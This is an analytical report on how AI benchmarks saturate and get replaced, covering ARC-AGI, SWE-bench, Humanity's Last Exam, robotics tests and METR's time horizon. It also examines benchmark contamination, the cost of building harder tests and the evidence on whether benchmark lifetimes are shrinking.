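The table rates the 2018 Atari protocol, SABER, SuperGLUE and Humanity's Last Exam. The ratings are judgements, and not every benchmark was trying to meet every criterion. For example, Machado and colleagues did not intend the 2018 protocol to add headroom, so its lack of extra headroom is not a failure.

| Criterion | 2018 Atari protocol | SABER | SuperGLUE | Humanity's Last Exam |
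|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Fair: blocks memorised sequences but not other shortcuts | Fair: same games and same shortcuts | Poor: top systems still failed simple tests of the same skills | Fair: broad expert questions, but errors caused some of the failures |
| Headroom | Fair: unchanged on purpose | Good: the best agent's median against the world records was about 3% in 2019 | Poor: 18 points at launch, gone within two years | Good at launch, but models have since used up most of it |
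| Enough questions | Fair: 60 games, but few training runs on each | Poor: one run on most games | Fair: some tasks have only a few hundred questions | Good: 2,500 questions |
| Correct marking | Good: the game keeps the score | Fair: longer episodes expose more emulator faults, and some records are estimates | Fair: people can reasonably disagree about some answers | Poor: only 668 questions passed a later check unchanged |
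| Resistance to memorisation | Good: sticky actions | Good: sticky actions | Fair: hidden test answers, but a fixed test | Fair: fewer searchable questions, but the test is public |
| Independent authorship | Good: commercial designers | Good: commercial designers | Fair: outside proposals, but the team chose the tasks | Fair: many outside authors, all writing for an AI test |
| Cost | Poor: about a year on one processor per agent | Poor: about the same | Good: existing data and cheap to run | Fair: expensive to write, cheap to run |
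| Continuity | Fair: same games, but old scores are not comparable | Fair: raw scores are easy to convert, but time limits differ | Poor: kept only two of GLUE's nine tasks | Poor: a new test, with some questions replaced after release |
| Retirement rule | None | None | None | None |

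## How long do harder replacements last, and what do they cost?

A good benchmark takes months and often a lot of money to build, so whether a harder replacement is worth building depends partly on how long it stays useful. One famous replacement lasted almost 19 years, but several recent ones lasted less than two.

### From chess to Go

Chess was the standard challenge for AI until May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Attention quickly moved to Go, an ancient Chinese board game. That July, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) explained that Deep Blue had relied mainly on fast, blind searching through possible moves, and called this approach "powerless against the intricacies of Go". The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the newspaper that it "may be a hundred years" before a computer beat humans at Go, according to Smithsonian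 Magazine. He added that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of practice.

Some people also expected Go to be a better research subject than chess. The computer designer Danny Hillis said chess had been the fruit fly for studying logic and Go might be the fruit fly for studying intuition. David Fotland, who sold one of the few commercial Go programs, thought writing a strong one would teach researchers more about making computers think like people. The chess news site ChessBase disagreed in *Forget chess*, predicting that brute calculation would probably win first, as it had in chess.

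In May 2014, Hot Air's *The mystery of Go, the ancient game that computers still can't win* described expert-level Go as one of AI's greatest unsolved riddles. Seventeen months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five of their games. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, it then beat Lee Sedol, a player of the highest professional rank, by four games to one in March 2016, and Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017.

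Hut's forecast was about 80 years too long, but people who said Go would need a new method were right. AlphaGo still searched through moves, but it used neural networks to choose which moves to consider and to estimate how good a position was. AlphaGo probably taught researchers little about human thinking, since a later version learned entirely by playing against itself.

Go had advantages that most modern benchmarks lack. Nobody had to write it or check an answer key. A match between two players also has no maximum score, so Go could still rank programs after they had passed every human.

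### MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU, a test of general knowledge, lasted about four years. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, has harder questions and controls for the order of the answers, as Ulurmak and Kurban describe. It offers ten answers instead of four, which cuts the expected score for guessing from 25% to 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 73% when MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, so the new test started with about half as much room for improvement as MMLU did.

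The best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 8% in early 2025. Less than two years later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because the newer model could use tools and some of the questions had changed.

The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it in October 2026. HLE-Diamond is therefore more a corrected edition than a harder successor. Its cleaner questions make scores easier to trust, but stronger models can beat Opus 5.5 by at most 32 points, and Anthropic already had a stronger model by November.

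### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified is a corrected version of SWE-bench. OpenAI had three experienced engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original and kept 500 of them. When the new benchmark came out in August 2024, GPT-4o could solve about a third of its problems. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI traced part of this plateau to the faulty problems that its audit had found. In one, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the description specifies one repair, but the tests check three.

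Unlike the faults, exposure to the answers raised scores. The problems come from public software projects that AI companies also use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem, in up to 15 exchanges, to test what they had memorized. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the repair, including the line numbers. Because GPT-5 had seen the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

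If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, a model without inside knowledge could score at most 83.6%, and the best model scored within three points of that. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points. In one of these, its written reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. Further gains could therefore have come from better memory as easily as from better programming.

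OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks and that software engineers, in a separate review, found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

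If the engineers are right that 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 65.9%, so at least 14.4 points of the top score of 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests check too little, but the engineers gave this as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark. The remaining five points or so probably came from tasks with unfair requirements that the model guessed or had seen before.

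OpenAI blames the practice of taking tasks automatically from a project's history. Programmers write tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution, so these tasks tend to be unfair. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for benchmarks, which will cost more.

### Three generations of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that need little knowledge and can be solved by ordinary people. François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. Three months later ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, announced ARC-AGI-2, on which language models alone scored 0%. The blogger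 ddxgz describes that version as almost saturated by March 2026, when ARC-AGI-3 replaced it.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set the human baseline, paying $115 for each 90-minute session. People could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. GPT-5.5, released in April, still scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

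In July, a system built by outside researchers scored 100% on the public demonstration games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. This was weak evidence because anyone could study those games. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, provided stronger evidence by scoring 62.7% or 99.9% on games that ARC Prize does not publish, depending on the software that connected it to the game.

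ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down, while the other version also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. At a low reasoning setting the gap was even wider, with 17.5% on the standard software and 98.0% on the other version. About six months after its release, ARC-AGI-3 is therefore saturated when hidden reasoning is preserved, but not under the standard protocol. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

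ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after models could finish the games. In the more generous setup, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says this does not amount to general intelligence, because the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals. It is considering how a next generation of the benchmark could test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

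| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (2020) | Nearly 90% (2024) | About 4 years | MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) | Under 2 years | HLE-Diamond |
| SWE-bench Verified | About 33% (August 2024) | 80.9% (February 2026) | 18 months | OpenAI stopped reporting it |
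| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) | Over 4 years | ARC-AGI-2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0% (March 2025) | "Almost saturated" (March 2026) | 1 year | ARC-AGI-3 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (model of September 2026) | 6 months | ARC Prize is planning another version |

In both the coding and the ARC-AGI series, each replacement lasted less time than the test before it. But famous cases are a biased sample, because a benchmark often becomes famous when a system beats it.

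### Surveys of many benchmarks

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. They sorted the record scores by the shape of their curves over time, using only curves with at least five records spread over a year or more. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, some of which report several measures:

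| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Long flat stretch, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

A curve can flatten because systems have reached the ceiling, because methods have stopped improving, or because researchers have lost interest. Ott and colleagues could not tell these causes apart because they did not know the ceilings of most benchmarks. Some flat curves later rose in a burst, which is a reason not to retire a benchmark as soon as its scores stop rising. The website that supplied their results was also missing about two-thirds of the record scores in a sample they checked.

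In Deveci and Ataman's November 2025 survey, models had scored above 80% on 27 of 52 benchmarks. Of the remaining benchmarks, 15 came out in 2025 and ten came out earlier, eight of them in 2024. Models had therefore passed 80% on at most 27 of the 37 benchmarks released before 2025, or 73%, which doesn't support the survey's conclusion that they had passed nearly all of them. Models had also had less time to pass the newer benchmarks.

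Robotics offers the most careful dating. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, published in November 2026, covers 44 robot control programs and four simulated tests in which robot arms handle objects. It rates programs and tasks on a single scale, the Elo scale familiar from chess. If a program's rating is μ and a task's is β, the expected score is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((β − μ) ÷ 400))

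The Elo curve is the Rasch curve from test theory in different units. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91%. Under the paper's rule, a test is saturated when the best program has an expected score of at least 50% on 90% of the test's tasks.

| Test | Released | Time to saturation |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | June 2023 | At most 12 months |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | May 2024 | 7 months |
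| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | May 2024 | 21 months |
| RoboTwin 2.0, tidy scenes | June 2025 | Already saturated at release |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | June 2025 | 16 months |
| RoboDojo | July 2026 | Forecast: 14 months |

The paper's range of 7 to 21 months covers only tests that were hard when they came out, so it leaves out the one that was saturated from the start. The RoboDojo forecast depends on programs continuing to improve as fast as they have since June 2026. The forecast date may be too late, because the fitted data omit Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which the company says averaged 65% on RoboDojo, compared with 42% for the best program included.

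Harder robotics benchmarks have not always lasted longer. For the same program, the odds of success on a typical RoboDojo task are about 1,200 times lower than on a typical LIBERO task. If progress continues at its recent pace, a successor released when RoboDojo saturates, and as hard as the past trend predicts, would last only about eight months. To last a year, it would need tasks so hard that the best current program would be expected to score about 2% on the easiest of them.

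### Are benchmarks' lives getting shorter?

In their 2026 review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban accept that the field keeps replacing saturated tests. But they say it is still unclear whether benchmarks stay useful for less time than they used to, and they decline to estimate an average lifetime. They say an answer would need dated score histories, uncertainty estimates, and a definition of usefulness that researchers fix before they look at the data.

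A benchmark's end of life has to be defined before seeing the scores, because choosing the limit afterwards can make a trend appear or disappear. For example, Humanity's Last Exam had reached the end of its life by November 2026 if the limit is 70%, but not if it is 80%.

Measuring a benchmark's lifetime requires dated scores, because the lifetime starts when people begin to use the test seriously, which may be later than its publication. ARC-AGI-1 may have lasted so long partly because few people worked on it before the ARC Prize competition began in 2024. The scores also have to come from the same protocol throughout, or a change in the software connecting the model to the test, as in ARC-AGI-3, can look like the sudden end of a benchmark.

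Estimates of how long benchmarks last are uncertain because scores are noisy and some benchmarks are still in use. Suppose five benchmarks came out in 2018 and lasted one, two, three, four and five years, and five more came out at the start of 2024 and will have the same lifetimes. At the end of 2026, a researcher averages the lifetimes of the benchmarks that have ended. The 2018 group averages three years, but the 2024 group averages two, because only its one-, two- and three-year benchmarks have ended. Lifetimes seem to have fallen by a third, although they are the same in both groups.

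 A fairer comparison is the share of each group still useful after two years, which is three out of five in both.

The existing evidence does not yet meet these conditions. The coding and ARC-AGI series suggest that successive benchmarks saturate faster, while the robot tests show no clear trend. Replacements can saturate within months, but nobody has shown that their average lifetime is falling.

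### Why harder questions cost more

*The Benchmark Ceiling*, a 2026 working paper, sets out an economic model of replacement. A benchmark's validity, B, is the weighted sum of its questions' power to tell systems apart. A system's score then has three parts:

score = true ability + systematic bias + (random error ÷ B)

If B halves, the random error doubles. B falls as models improve and as the questions become familiar, and new questions restore it:

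next year's validity = (1 − share lost) × this year's validity + validity added

Suppose a test loses half its validity each year and its builders add 30 units of validity a year. Its validity settles at 60 units, where the 30 lost each year equal the 30 added. If faster progress raises the yearly loss to 75%, the same work maintains only 40 units.

The paper also assumes that the cost of a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, because fewer people can write harder ones. A useful question has to be near the level of the best models, so each generation of questions costs more than the last.

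Builders have too little reason to pay this cost, since others receive most of the benefit. Suppose another $100,000 of checking would be worth $300,000 in total to the people who rely on a test, but its builder would receive only a quarter of that. The builder would spend $100,000 to gain $75,000, so it wouldn't do the checking.

The cost assumption rests on data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

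This shows that difficult work costs more, but not that the cost rises ever more steeply. The data cover AI training and evaluation tasks in general, not only benchmark questions, and micro1 has a commercial interest in presenting experts as scarce. A test can also be hard for machines without being hard for people, as ARC-AGI was. Its puzzles needed careful design, but members of the public could check that they were solvable.

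AI may reduce some of these costs. OpenAI used models to find faults in SWE-Bench Pro, and says they can now inspect tests and failed attempts at a depth that was impractical until recently. Writing new tests seems harder to automate. METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

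### Broken comparisons and unused tests

Replacing a benchmark also disrupts the record of progress. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimates for models it had already tested changed. METR reports that the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated time for the horizon to double fell from 165 days to 131.

The robotics paper shows one way to repair such a break. Of its 44 programs, 25 had run on at least two tests, and the researchers used these to put the tests on a common scale. To check the method, they hid a program's results on one test and predicted them from its other results. The predicted average score was wrong by 6.8 points, compared with 11.9 when they used other programs' average on the same tasks. Linking tests this way therefore allows rough comparisons, but it cannot rank programs whose scores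 are close, and it works only if people keep running some programs on both the old test and the new one.

Many new benchmarks never gain enough users to justify their cost. Ott and colleagues found that only 51% of the benchmarks in their collection had results from three or more dates. Among language datasets that first appeared in the results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the rest combined.

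The team then compared 20 popular datasets with 20 neglected ones. Seven of the popular datasets had their own public leaderboard, but none of the neglected ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the neglected ones. Builders can easily add a leaderboard, but most lack a well-known affiliation, so a good successor from an obscure team may go unused.

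### Tests that change continually

One alternative is to keep a benchmark's format and replace its questions regularly. On Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, people try to write questions that fool a current model. Other people check the answers, and the questions help build the next, harder round. LiveBench takes questions from recent material and marks models' responses against objective answers instead of using another model as the judge.

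Both approaches have weaknesses that fresh questions do not fix. Dynabench selects questions that defeat current models, and Bowman and Dahl argue that such questions may not represent the skill being tested. LiveBench limits memorisation, but its leading models still scored too close together to rank reliably.

Changing questions also makes it hard to tell whether models have improved. Suppose the best model scores 60% on January's questions and a newer one scores 70% on June's. The newer model may be better, or June's questions may be easier. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend keeping some anchor questions the same in every edition. If the January model also scores 70% on June's questions but both models score 60% on the anchor questions, the apparent progress came from easier questions.

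The anchor questions have to stay secret, or models will learn them, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* suggests hiding the questions and publishing everything else about the process, such as who wrote them, how the builders tested for leaks and how close the test is to saturation. That seems a sensible compromise, though it depends on trust in whoever holds the questions. All of this needs permanent staff, and Ott and colleagues doubted in 2022 whether continually updated benchmarks would be practical enough for wide use.

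### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, has no maximum score. METR sets the length of most tasks by paying skilled professionals, who average about five years of experience, to attempt them. METR can add longer tasks without changing the unit, so results from 2019 and 2026 can appear on one chart.

In 2026, METR ran short of tasks that were hard enough for the best models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes. Those tasks made up more than a third of the set, so much of it revealed almost nothing about the model's limits. The paper argued that adding longer tasks would be easy, since METR had the money.

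Replies to the post, including some from METR staff, explained why it was not. Researchers had spent several person-years measuring how long people take to complete tasks from two of METR's main sources, and the data were still incomplete. Fewer people can complete longer tasks, and most work that takes more than 16 hours is hard to turn into a self-contained test because it depends on outside knowledge or other people. METR had also helped Epoch AI develop the MirrorCode tasks, but models had solved some of them before the set was finished.

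METR responded in November with a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that AI can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

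The time horizon can therefore measure somewhat more capable models again, but it will soon need longer tasks. At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, from 40 hours to 400, or ten working weeks. If METR wanted 30 tasks of that length and paid three people to attempt each one, measuring the human times alone would take 36,000 hours, about 18 years of full-time work for one person. Estimating the times would be much cheaper but less reliable.

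METR's open-ended tasks also leave models room to improve. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks can stay difficult without taking weeks, because success depends on judgement and a computer cannot check it. But people then have to agree on what good judgement is, and their disagreements add to the measurement error.
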